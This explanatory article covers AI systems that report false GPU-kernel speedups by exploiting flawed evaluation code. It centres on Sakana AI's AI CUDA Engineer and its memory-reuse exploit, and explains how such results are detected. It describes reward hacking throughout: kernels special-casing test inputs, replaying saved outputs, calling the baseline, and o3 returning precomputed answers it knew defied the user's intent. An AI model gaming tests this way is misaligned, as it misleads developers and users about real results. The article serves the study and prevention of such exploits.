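# False performance gains from AI systems that exploit flawed evaluation code

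## How an automated system measures and reports a speedup

Automated research and optimization systems use AI models to improve computer programs, algorithms and mathematical constructions. A system proposes many candidate programs, scores each one with evaluation code, and reports the best. This approach suits any problem where a computer can do the scoring, and it has produced real gains. It characteristically fails when the evaluation code has a bug. The best-scoring candidate may then be one that exploits the bug, leading the developers to announce a false discovery. In a well-known case from February 2025, outside programmers disproved the hundredfold speedup that the Tokyo company Sakana AI had claimed for its system, the AI CUDA Engineer.

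Many of the documented cases concern GPU kernels. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI, and a kernel is a small program that runs one operation on it, such as a matrix multiplication. *Programming Model*, a chapter in NVIDIA's guide to CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, explains that an application starts on the computer's main processor, the CPU, which launches the kernel. The GPU then runs the kernel in many parallel threads, often millions, while the CPU is free to go on with other code. This overlap makes programs faster, but timing code on the CPU that doesn't wait for the GPU can stop the timer before the kernel has finished.

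### Why faster kernels are worth money

Good kernels take a long time to write. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer, and a version for NVIDIA's Hopper chips took two years from the chips' release. Meanwhile, the slower code runs on thousands of machines day and night. A web post about the benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone used over half a million kilowatt-hours a day. At that scale, even a 5% speedup saves real energy and money.

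Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement *AlphaEvolve* describes a system that improves programs by proposing and scoring changes. It reports that the system reduces the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

### One evaluation, step by step

KernelBench supplies a concrete example. One of its tasks asks for the product of two matrices, the first with 256 rows and 131,072 columns, the second with 131,072 rows and 256 columns. The harness (the evaluation code that runs a candidate, tests its output and times it) goes through these steps:

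1. It fills both matrices with random numbers.
2. It runs the reference implementation, the trusted version of the operation, and keeps the output. Here the reference is one line of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks.
3. It runs the candidate kernel on the same two matrices.
4. It compares the two outputs number by number, and rejects the candidate if any pair differs by more than a set tolerance. The candidate has to pass this comparison on five sets of random inputs.
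5. It times the baseline and the candidate. Each gets three warm-up runs and then 100 timed runs, and the harness takes the mean.
6. It divides the baseline's time by the candidate's. If the baseline needs 2 milliseconds and the candidate 1, the speedup is 2.

Step 4 allows a tolerance because computers round their results. Each number in this output is a sum of 131,072 products, and two correct kernels that add the products in a different order will round differently, so a test for exact equality would reject good kernels. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab set both the absolute and the relative tolerance at 0.01, so a value may differ from the reference by up to 0.01 plus 1% of the reference value. The researchers call this generous and chose it to allow for lower precision and different algorithms. However, if every correct output value on a task is within 0.01 of zero, a kernel that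 returns only zeros would pass.

To time the candidate program, the harness places one marker before it in the GPU's queue of work and another after it, then measures the time between them. KernelBench uses the reference implementation, run in PyTorch's default mode, both to check the output and as the baseline for speed. Other evaluations check the output against one program and use a different, faster one as the baseline.

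### KernelBench as first released

The February 2025 benchmark has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can fuse, doing them all in one pass to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. Each task fixes the shape (dimensions) of its inputs, and only their values change from test to test. The designers wanted fast kernels specialized for one shape, so they did not test other shapes, and they used only five random inputs to keep the evaluation quick.

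Ouyang and colleagues checked whether five tests were enough by running 100 generated kernels through both five tests and 100 tests. Fifty kernels passed every test in both rounds. Nineteen returned wrong values and failed every test in both rounds. The rest did not compile, crashed, or gave an output of the wrong shape. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, which is decent evidence that five random inputs catch ordinary programming mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about exploits, because a kernel that works only for the kind of numbers the harness generates will pass 100 such tests as easily as five.

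To rank models, the benchmark uses a score with an adjustable threshold p:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup is greater than p) / (all tasks)

With p = 0, the score is the share of kernels that are correct, and with p = 1, it is the share that are both correct and faster than the baseline. In early 2025, the best models produced a correct kernel that beat the baseline on fewer than 20% of tasks when given one attempt at each. Correctness is no longer the main obstacle. In *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had five attempts per task and produced at least one correct kernel for 98% of tasks, under stricter tests than the original ones. Several groups have now repaired weaknesses in the 2025 design.

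### Why search finds bugs

Most systems run a search loop, in which they repeatedly propose candidates, score them and build on the best. In AlphaEvolve, one component assembles a prompt, language models write new programs, evaluators score the programs, and a database stores them. An evolutionary algorithm then picks which stored programs appear in later prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used simpler loops. They drew 100 independent samples per task from the model DeepSeek-V3 and kept the best, which raised its fast_1 score on Level 2 from 4% to 37%. With DeepSeek-R1, they fed error messages and timings back to the model over ten rounds, and the score rose from 36% to 72%. Reinforcement learning is also a search loop, because training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of program that scored well.

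All of these methods depend on many tries, and many tries are also what it takes to hit a rare bug. Suppose that one candidate in 200 happens to exploit a flaw in the harness, and that the tries are independent. The probability that 200 tries contain at least one exploit is

1 − (199/200)^200 ≈ 63%.

Two hundred is a realistic number. *TurboEvolve* (2026), an evolutionary search method, evaluates 100 programs per run on KernelBench tasks and 800 on mathematical ones. The same formula gives 39% for 100 programs and 98% for 800. AlphaEvolve's models generate hundreds or thousands of modifications per task, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

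The system then reports the highest speedup among its candidates. A kernel that does the full computation might reach a speedup of 1.5, while one that skips the work can reach 100, so a single exploit outranks every legitimate candidate in the run. Because of this selection, a flaw that affects 0.5% of candidates affects 63% of reported results.

How often real systems hit an exploit varies a great deal with the set-up. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7% of the runs of OpenAI's o3 on one suite of software tasks. On a second suite it was more than 43 times as common. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that this may be because the model could read the entire scoring function there. The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, flagged 589 agent submissions, or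 14.5% of the total, as exploits. At that rate, ten independent tries would include at least one exploit 79% of the time. An agent's tries are not independent, since each builds on the last, but it is hard to see how that would make an exploit less likely.

Reusing earlier candidates may well spread exploits. At each round, *Kernel-Smith* (2026), an evolutionary kernel search, gives the model the reference implementation and earlier candidates, some chosen for their high ranking and others for diversity. This helps spread good ideas, but if an exploit tops the ranking, the search gives the model its code as an example of success, and later candidates copy it. Reinforcement learning also spreads exploits. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack found in training, some of them very crude. In one, the "new" kernel just calls the baseline. In another, it calls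 the baseline and then passes the result through a custom kernel that copies it unchanged.

### Why averages mislead

Developers usually summarize a system's results over many tasks in one number, and a handful of false results can dominate that number. Take 100 tasks. On 95 of them the system found an honest speedup of 1.3, and on the other five an exploit produced a false speedup of 100. The mean is

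(95 × 1.3 + 5 × 100) / 100 ≈ 6.2,

although no task had a speedup anywhere near 6.2. The median is 1.3. The geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 speedups and takes the hundredth root, comes to about 1.6. It is the customary average for ratios, and Zhang and colleagues use it, but it too is inflated here.

The five false results affect a threshold score differently from a mean. At p = 1 they do little harm, since fast_1 is 100% when the true figure is 95% or a little more. At p = 2 the score is 5%, and every kernel counted in it is false. Exploits make up a larger share of the kernels that clear a higher threshold, so the largest reported speedups need the most checking. A reader who has only a mean should ask for the full list of speedups. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reported its first results as percentiles, which at least let a reader see when there are a few extreme outliers.

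### One operation and the whole program

Even a genuine speedup of one operation says little about the program that contains it. If the operation takes a fraction f of the program's running time and becomes s times faster, then

program speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a program when only part of it gets faster. If an operation takes 5% of the program's running time and becomes 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.95 + 0.0005), or about 1.05. Making the operation infinitely fast would add almost nothing to that.

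AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix-multiplication kernel in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, and total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up roughly 5% of the training time. At Google's scale, a 1% reduction still saves a lot of money. Google DeepMind reported both figures, whereas many announcements give only the kernel speedup. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids this problem by installing each generated kernel in the software that serves a language model to its users and measuring how long they wait for the first token (a word or piece of a word) and for each one after that.

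### Exploits, noise and legitimate shortcuts

A surprisingly high speedup may be noise rather than an exploit, since running times vary between runs and a search for the fastest candidate favors lucky timings as well as fast code. In KernelBench, the standard deviation of the timed runs stayed below 3% of the mean. If the runs vary independently, the average of 100 has a standard error of about 0.3% or less, and the luckiest of 200 equally fast candidates will look less than 1% faster than it is. Heat and changing clock speeds can shift many runs together, so the true error is probably larger, but such noise does not produce a 100-fold speedup. Noise also disappears when the measurement is repeated, while an exploit usually survives a second measurement with the same harness because the harness repeats the same error.

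The speedup may also be real and come from a clever shortcut. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, in which every entry off the diagonal is zero. The PyTorch reference builds the full matrix, including the zeros, and performs an ordinary multiplication. Several models instead wrote a kernel that scales each row of the other matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry, which was 13 times faster. This shortcut gives the right answer for every input that the task allows.

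GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The standard test draws its inputs between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. The kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged, for a recorded speedup of 374 times. It ran a correct kernel for inputs of any other shape, but would give a wrong answer for an input of the tested shape that contained a negative number. Zhang and colleagues allow a kernel to specialize in the shape of its inputs, which is common practice in GPU programming, but not to rely on the particular values used in the test. Other cases are harder to judge, and METR warns that telling a clever optimization from a brittle hack often takes expert knowledge of the task.

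The general name for what the ReLU kernel does is reward hacking: getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A closely related term is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A formal version comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁ be the score that the system optimizes and J₂ the true value of the result. The two are hackable if there are two possible behaviors, π and π′, such that

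J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The score can rank two kernels in the opposite order from their true value. For example, the kernel that returns its input scores higher than one that correctly computes ReLU with a speedup of 1.1, even though it is less useful.

This definition does not refer to intent. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that was supposed to generate an oscillating signal but instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers. Rogero (2026) writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that early learning algorithms found such behaviors "more or less by accident", and that training reinforced them because they scored well. Some newer models appear to recognize what they are doing. After o3 had planned to return an answer that the scoring code had already computed, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's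 intention, and it answered no each time. Whether a model recognizes what it is doing matters for judging the model, but the speedup is false either way, and the same checks expose it.

### Four things that can be wrong

An automated system calculates a speedup by dividing the baseline's running time by that of a candidate program whose output passed a test on a chosen task. Errors in the timing, the output test, the baseline or the task can make the reported speedup wrong.

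The timer may miss part of the work, for instance when a kernel moves its computation to a second stream (a separate queue of GPU work) that the harness does not time. The output may match the reference even though the kernel did not compute it during the timed runs, as when it saves its correct answers during the output test and replays them later. The baseline may be slower than anything a competent user would run. GPT-5.5's average speedup on KernelBench fell from 1.43 to 0.88 after Zhang and colleagues switched on a standard hardware setting for PyTorch and tightened the output test, mostly because of the setting. The task may also require no computation. The same researchers discarded three Level 2 tasks because the correct output is zero whatever the input.

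## The AI CUDA Engineer's hundredfold speedup and how it was disproved

On February 20, 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to turn PyTorch code into faster GPU kernels. The company reported speedups as high as 10 to 100 times. By the next day, programmers on the social network X were challenging the results, and on February 22 Sakana apologized. The critics worked from kernels that Sakana had published, and the decisive test simply ran two programs in the opposite order.

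### How the system worked

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. In the first, a language model rewrites a piece of PyTorch code as a plain function that takes all its parameters as inputs. In the second, a model translates that function into CUDA. If the result does not compile or gives wrong numbers, another model summarizes the error and the translating model tries again. The models translated 229 of KernelBench's 250 tasks.

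The third stage is a search loop of ten rounds. In each round, a group of language models proposes four new kernels, which the harness tests and times, for a total of 40 per task. The prompt for each round includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest so that the model can infer what made the later ones better. Some prompts also include an instruction to combine ideas from several earlier kernels. In the fourth stage, the system searches an archive of its earlier kernels for those written for similar tasks and gives them to the model as examples. Lange and colleagues put the cost at about $15 per kernel in language model fees and the time at under two hours.

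In this design, an exploit with the highest speedup appears last in the list, as the best example, and the archive can carry it over to other tasks.

The system also found gains that look ordinary. On ResNet-18, a well-known image-recognition network and one of the Level 3 tasks, translation alone gave a speedup of 1.04. The search then raised the speedup to about 1.4 by fusing two small steps into one kernel, rearranging the threads to fit the shape of the data and making better use of the chip's fast shared memory. The translated code still called PyTorch's own routines for the convolutions, which account for most of the arithmetic, so one would expect a modest gain from improving the steps in between.

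### What Sakana announced and what it measured

Sakana's launch post described kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than both ordinary and compiled PyTorch code. Clark (2025) quotes the post in *Import AI 401*, including the company's hope that the technology would make large models faster to train and run. The project page by Lange and colleagues highlights a 381-fold speedup for instance normalization, which rescales the values in each channel of an image, and a 147-fold speedup for multiplying lower triangular matrices, in which every entry above the diagonal is zero.

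The paper's median speedups are far smaller. Lange and colleagues compared their kernels with PyTorch in its default mode and with the output of PyTorch's compiler, which automatically optimizes a model before running it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup over default PyTorch | 1.13 | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| Median speedup over compiled PyTorch | 2.53 | 1.45 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
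| Tasks at least as fast as default PyTorch | 63 | 93 | 30 | 186 |

The abstract gives a median speedup of 1.52, but this covers only the 186 tasks in the bottom row. Lange and colleagues counted a task as a success if its speedup was at least 1, so the median over successes cannot fall below 1, however badly the system does on other tasks. The median over all tasks, 1.34, is the fairer summary. The tool is useful by either measure, but both medians are far below 10.

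Some of the press turned the claim about kernels into a claim about whole models. ARPU's *Sakana AI Claims 100x Boost in AI Training Efficiency*, which drew on a report in Nikkei Asia, described a system that might speed up the development and deployment of AI by 10 to 100 times. The paper could not support this even if every kernel had been genuine. Lange and colleagues optimized only the forward pass, which computes a network's output. Training also needs a backward pass, which determines how to adjust the network's parameters, and they left optimizing it to future work. For the complete networks in Level 3, the median kernel was slightly slower than the code PyTorch's compiler generates automatically.

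METR had measured almost the same thing a week earlier. Its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports an average speedup of 1.81 for OpenAI's o3-mini-high working as an agent on a modified version of KernelBench, and 2.01 when METR took the best result of several models on each task. Lange and colleagues cite this work and reasonably object that averages make it hard to tell how robust the gains are. Still, the two documents together show that similar systems on similar tasks typically made kernels no more than about twice as fast, so the hundredfold results were outliers that needed their own explanation.

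### How outsiders caught it

An X user called main_horse retimed one of the published kernels, for which Sakana had reported a speedup of about 150x, and found it three times slower than PyTorch. This was probably the kernel for triangular matrices, since the project page lists a speedup of 147x for it.

A slower time on someone else's computer is weak evidence by itself, because the hardware or software version might differ. Much stronger evidence came when main_horse swapped the order in which the reference implementation and the candidate kernel ran. The order should not affect the result of a sound correctness check, but the kernel failed after the swap. It passed only when the reference had run just before it, so some of its correct output had to be coming from the reference.

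A kernel that skips most of its work should measure as fast in any accurate timing, yet this one was slow when main_horse timed it. The slow time probably comes from a run in which the kernel did the whole multiplication, but it is unclear how that run differed from Sakana's. Either way, no version of the kernel was both correct and fast.

Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, also argued on X that CUDA code this plain could not beat cuBLAS, the library PyTorch uses for matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years. Sakana AI's own results support him. On its leaderboard, the top-ranked kernel for the 131,072-column multiplication used as an example above has a speedup of 0.07, meaning it took about 14 times as long as PyTorch. Lange and colleagues also write that matrix multiplication was hard to improve, which they attribute to the lack of such highly optimized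 code in the models' training data.

Triangular matrices do allow a real shortcut, because a kernel can skip the zeros. How much this saves is easy to work out. When two lower triangular matrices with n rows are multiplied, the entry in row i and column j of the product needs only i − j + 1 multiplications, and entries above the diagonal need none. Added up over the whole matrix, that is

n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 ≈ n³/6,

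against n³ for an ordinary multiplication. The shortcut therefore explains a factor of six at most. To reach 147, the kernel would also have had to do its arithmetic about 25 times as fast as cuBLAS.

Beyer's second point was that Sakana should have stopped to think when two of its benchmark results differed wildly. The paper contains more discrepancies of this kind. Lange and colleagues used the triangular task in several experiments on the design of their search, where the best reported speedup is 4.51. Most of the other versions of the search ended with a speedup below 1, meaning they made the operation slower. The paper's bar chart shows a best speedup of about 4 on instance normalization, against 381 on the project page. Results can vary between runs of a search, but a factor of 30 or 90 on the same operation is a reason to inspect the code before publishing.

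### The memory exploit, step by step

The flaw depends on how PyTorch manages GPU memory. When a program frees a block of memory, PyTorch's allocator keeps the block in a pool and reuses it for the next request of that size. It does not erase the old contents, because erasing takes time. A new "empty" output buffer may therefore be full of old numbers, which is harmless as long as the kernel overwrites all of them.

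Inside the harness, the sequence went wrong as follows:

1. The harness runs the reference implementation, which writes the correct answer into a block of GPU memory.
2. The program releases that block, and the allocator returns it to the pool with the answer still in it.
3. The candidate asks for an output buffer of the same size. The allocator gives it the block that has just become free.
4. The candidate writes a few of the numbers, or none, and returns the buffer as its output.
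5. The harness compares the buffer with the reference's answer. Wherever the candidate wrote nothing, it is comparing the old correct answer with itself.

Step 2 can happen even though the harness still needs the reference's answer for the comparison, because memory can hold two copies of that answer. Suppose a reference multiplies two lower triangular matrices and then, in a second operation, clears everything above the diagonal of the product. Those entries were already zero, so the temporary buffer from the first operation holds the complete answer. PyTorch releases that buffer and keeps the final one.

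A faulty kernel can pass the check if it runs after the reference. Say the correct output is 3, 1, 4, 2, and the kernel computes only the first number. If the reference has just run, the buffer already holds all four numbers, so the kernel writes a 3 over the 3 and the output is correct. If the kernel runs first, in a buffer that happens to contain zeros, the output is 3, 0, 0, 0 and the check rejects it.

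Neither more tests nor a stricter tolerance would have caught the exploit. KernelBench draws new random inputs for every test, but it runs the reference on them immediately before the candidate, so the leftover answer that the candidate copies is always correct for the current inputs and matches the reference exactly. That exact match is a clue, because rounding nearly always makes an independent calculation differ slightly. A harness that recorded the largest difference, and not just whether the candidate passed, would have shown zero on every test.

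The timer, meanwhile, may have worked perfectly. It can accurately record how long a kernel takes to do almost nothing.

A model can produce a false speedup like this without trying to cheat. Language models often write kernels that compute only part of the output, for example because they launch too few threads. A sound harness would have rejected such a kernel, but this one accepted it. Because the kernel skipped most of the work, it was also extremely fast, so the search kept it. Kyo Takano, a Japanese programmer, argued along these lines at the height of the criticism, in posts collected on a Japanese wiki page, Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. In his view, Sakana had used equal outputs as a proxy for equal computations, and the previous result had passed the check because of unexpected behavior in the kernel. He thought that such a flaw could only have been detected after the fact, and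 that it was certainly not deliberate.

Takano is surely right about the intent, but the claim that only hindsight could reveal the flaw is harder to accept. Even without foreseeing this particular exploit, someone could have noticed that a simple kernel appeared to be 25 times faster than the best library, or wondered why its speedup was 147 in one place and below 5 in another. The AI researcher Shane Gu was harsher in a Japanese post on February 21, saying that Sakana had made a grand announcement without running even the intuitive tests.

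### The same bug in KernelBench

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) describes the same flaw in KernelBench's own harness, which the team adapted when using reinforcement learning to train a model called Kevin to write kernels. Most of the team worked at Cognition, a company that makes AI coding agents, and one member, Simon Guo, also co-wrote KernelBench. According to the paper, the tested kernel reused the output of the reference implementation, which had run immediately before it, so a kernel that correctly computed only part of the result would still pass.

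They cite Sakana's paper, so they may well have known of the episode. Their account is still useful confirmation, because it concerns the original benchmark code and finds the fault in the same place as main_horse's swap test. Sakana took its tasks from KernelBench and probably inherited the flaw with them. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later release by the benchmark's developers, lists the extreme form among the common hacks. In that form, a kernel performs no computation and passes because the harness reads its output from the memory that the reference used.

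A bug like this is especially dangerous in reinforcement learning. Baronio and colleagues gave each correct kernel a score of 0.3 plus its speedup, and each incorrect kernel a score of zero. Under that rule, a legitimate kernel with a speedup of 1.5 earns 1.8, while one that skips nearly all the computation earns 100.3 if it is marked correct and appears 100 times faster.

Their fix was to always run the tested kernel before the reference, as in the swap test. When the tested kernel allocates memory, the reference has not yet computed the answer to the current test, so the kernel cannot find that answer in recycled memory. The fix works only if every test uses new inputs. With repeated inputs, the reference's answer from the previous round could still be in the memory pool.

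With this and several other repairs, Kevin's best kernels reached a mean speedup of 1.10 over default PyTorch on 100 tasks unseen in training. For each task, the researchers took the fastest correct kernel from 16 attempts of up to eight rounds each, and counted the speedup as zero if no kernel was correct. They also banned PyTorch's built-in operations, which Sakana's kernels could call, so the figure is not directly comparable with Sakana's. It still gives a sense of what a specialized model could do in 2025 once this loophole was closed.

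### The apology and the correction

In a statement on February 22, Sakana thanked main_horse and conceded that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". It said the system could also find other new exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana had since strengthened the correctness test and the timing code to eliminate many such loopholes, and was revising the paper and the results. It apologized deeply to its readers for the oversight.

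On February 24, Halfacree (2025) added Sakana's apology above his original article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The original article already mentioned that Sakana had thrown out some early results after discovering that the system reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. It is unclear whether Sakana found these cases before the launch or learned of them from main_horse. If Sakana found them before the launch, it knew about this type of exploit and removed the examples it had noticed without fixing the cause. In his February 24 newsletter, Clark called some of the results impressive and some of the kernels bogus, and compared the system to a student who marks his own homework.

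Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later told Nikkei Asia that he expected the real improvement to be closer to "the 10% to 100% level", based on preliminary results, according to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That corresponds to speedups between 1.1 and 2 times, which is about what METR had measured before the launch. Techmeme's headline still describes the original claim as a hundredfold speedup of training.

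The limitations section of the revised paper also acknowledges the exploit and credits main_horse. Its wording is milder than that of the public statement. It says the exploit occurred "in a small percentage of cases", without giving the percentage, and that the company had made the harness more robust "to eliminate such loopholes", where the public statement had said "many of" them.

Even if only a small percentage of all kernels were exploits, they could account for a large percentage of the reported results, because the search tried 40 kernels on each task and reported the fastest. If 1% of all kernels were exploits, spread randomly across the tasks, about 33% of tasks would have at least one. At 5%, about 87% would. The share of affected tasks could be much lower, because exploits probably cluster on a few tasks. The search builds on its own earlier successes, and some operations leave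 more useful data in memory than others.

Lange and colleagues also write that they had checked their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs and had looked for code that was trivial or exploited the test. Varying the inputs cannot expose memory reuse if the reference runs first, because the leftover answer changes with the inputs. Reading the code could have exposed the memory reuse, but evidently did not before the launch.

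In the same passage, Sakana discloses that it used the KernelBench tasks unfiltered to keep its results comparable with those of Ouyang and colleagues. METR had removed trivial or abnormal tasks, 43 by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's count, including some whose correct output hardly changes with the input. The lack of filtering affects some of the speedups highlighted in the paper. One is an 84-fold speedup for a sequence of operations that takes a mean and then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. If the mean has reduced the list to a single number, its share is always 1. The Stanford lab later repaired a Level 2 task with this defect. A kernel can answer such a task without doing the time-consuming convolution that comes first, and fixing the memory handling would not lower its speedup.

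### Figures that Sakana left in place

Sakana had promised to revise both its text and its results. As of November 2025, however, the paper still reported a median speedup of 1.52x on 186 successful tasks, and the project page still listed speedups of 381x on instance normalization and 147x on triangular matrices. Sakana had published a separate re-analysis with stricter tests that September.

The medians may be close to correct, because a few false extreme values change a median only a little, and 1.52 lies in the middle of Ha's revised range. Nobody can say how far the 1.52 median would fall without knowing which tasks were affected. The same reasoning does not support the two figures on the project page. The first is about 90 times the value in the paper's own chart, and the second is almost certainly the result that main_horse disproved.

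The archive contains 30,615 kernels, of which Lange and colleagues count 17,481 as correct. They call these kernels verified, and the project page still used that word in November 2025, but the original release was verified using the harness with the memory flaw. They released the archive partly so that others could use it to train open models to write better CUDA code. Anyone who selects the fastest "correct" kernels for training risks selecting the exploits first, and researchers who later used the archive did their own filtering.

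## Comparing a claimed speed with the limits of the hardware

The easiest check on a claimed speedup doesn't require the kernel's code. A chip can do only so many operations and move only so many bytes per second, so every task has a minimum running time on a given GPU. It can be calculated in a few lines from the size of the inputs, their number format and the GPU model. If the reported time is shorter than this minimum, there is a mistake in the timing, the output or the calculation of the minimum.

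### The calculation

The minimum time is

T_min = max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / peak memory bandwidth).

The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a GPU can fetch data for one part of a task while it does the arithmetic for another. An operation is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if the memory traffic does. The formula comes from the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson published in 2009. GPU engineers often call the result the "speed of light".

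The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on NVIDIA's H100 chip in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number. Each of the 4,096² outputs needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, which makes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations. At the chip's peak of 990 trillion operations per second, they take 0.138 milliseconds. The kernel must also read two matrices and write one, moving about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes 0.029 milliseconds. The longer of these times, 0.138 milliseconds, is the limit, so a shorter reported time is wrong.

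Many announcements give only a speedup. The largest possible speedup is the baseline's time divided by T_min, so if PyTorch needs 0.2 milliseconds for this multiplication, no kernel can be more than 1.45 times as fast. A 100-fold speedup is possible only if the baseline takes at least 100 times T_min. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), an AI agent's early kernels for one part of a language model appeared to be more than 1,000 times faster than the baseline because they were returning saved outputs. A real speedup of that size would have required the baseline to run at less than 0.1% of the speed the chip allows.

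Beyer's objection to Sakana's kernels uses similar reasoning. If both programs used the same kind of arithmetic, the 147-fold speedup on triangular matrices would have required PyTorch to run at about 4% of the chip's peak rate or less, even allowing for the skipped zeros.

### A memory-bound example

Most operations other than matrix multiplication and attention do little arithmetic per byte, so memory traffic sets their limit. Guo, Zadouri and Dao, in *Getting Memory-bound Kernels to Speed-of-Light*, wrote a softmax kernel for the H100 and tested it on a matrix with 16,384 rows and 131,072 columns. The matrix holds about 2.1 billion numbers of four bytes each, or 8.6 gigabytes. A kernel has to read all of it and write an output of the same size:

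17.2 GB / 3.35 TB per second ≈ 5.1 milliseconds.

The arithmetic hardly matters. Even ten operations per number would take only about 0.3 milliseconds on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units.

The kernel reached 3.01 terabytes per second, about 90% of the peak, which corresponds to 5.7 milliseconds. The code from PyTorch's compiler used just as much memory bandwidth but read the input twice, so its useful throughput was only about 2 terabytes per second, or 8.6 milliseconds. On this input, a softmax kernel could therefore be at most about 1.7 times as fast as the compiled version, and Guo and colleagues' kernel was about 1.5 times as fast.

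The same reasoning applies to the 374-fold speedup that GPT-5.5 recorded on ReLU. A correct ReLU kernel must read every input number and write every output number. PyTorch's version does little else, so on a large input a correct kernel can be hardly any faster.

### Choosing the right peak rate

Manufacturers publish the peak rates, but their data sheets are easy to misread. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion BF16 operations per second for the H100, twice the figure the Stanford lab used, and marks it with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* (2026), a university computing center's page on the chip, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity". Sparsity skips zeros in specially prepared matrices, and without it the rate is half as high. Someone who used the larger figure would calculate a minimum time of 0.07 milliseconds for the matrix example and accept an impossible time of 0.1 milliseconds.

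The H100 also comes in several versions. The SXM version has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and the PCIe version has 2, so the minimum softmax time is 5.1 milliseconds on the SXM and 8.6 on the PCIe. If an announcement does not name the version, the calculation should use the fastest one, to avoid rejecting a genuine result.

Numerical precision makes the largest difference. Suppose that the two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices arrive in FP32, the standard four-byte format. A kernel may be able to round the numbers to a shorter format and multiply them on the chip's tensor cores, special units for matrix arithmetic. These are the limits for an H100 SXM without sparsity:

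| Arithmetic used | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | Minimum time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 on ordinary units | 67 | 2.0 |
| TF32 on tensor cores | 495 | 0.28 |
| FP16 or BF16 on tensor cores | 990 | 0.14 |
| FP8 on tensor cores | 1,979 | 0.07 |

A kernel that does all the work in FP16 can beat the FP32 limit by a factor of nearly 15. Whether that is legitimate depends on the rules of the task and on how much rounding error the tolerance allows. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) allowed lower precision on KernelBench tasks and therefore used the FP16 limit to look for exploits. That avoids false alarms but makes the check much weaker for kernels that stay in FP32. In the matrix example, a kernel could compute 7% of the product in FP32, skip the rest, and still be no faster than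 the FP16 limit.

### How SOL-ExecBench derives its limits

Working out limits by hand is practical for one operation but not for hundreds of tasks. *SOL-ExecBench*, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models, and a tool called SOLAR calculates each task's limits on NVIDIA's B200 chip.

SOLAR first runs the PyTorch reference and records each operation and the shape of its data. It then rewrites each operation in an index notation that shows the dimensions of the inputs and the output. For a matrix multiplication with dimensions M, K and N, the notation gives M × K × N multiply-and-add steps and MK + KN + MN numbers to move. For an unfamiliar operation, a language model writes the conversion, and SOLAR checks it by comparing its output with PyTorch's. Finally, SOLAR applies the roofline formula. For example, one task multiplies two matrices and adds a third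 to the product. It moves about 126 megabytes and does roughly 54 billion operations, or 427 per byte. Moving the data takes only 0.016 milliseconds at the B200's 8 terabytes per second, so the arithmetic sets the limit, which SOLAR puts at 0.06 milliseconds.

For a sequence of operations, the limit also depends on which memory traffic is counted. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two matrix multiplications in a row. The minimum runtime is 1.00 microsecond for two separate kernels and 0.82 microseconds for a fused one. A check for false gains needs to use the fused limit, because a legitimate fused kernel can run faster than the limit for separate kernels.

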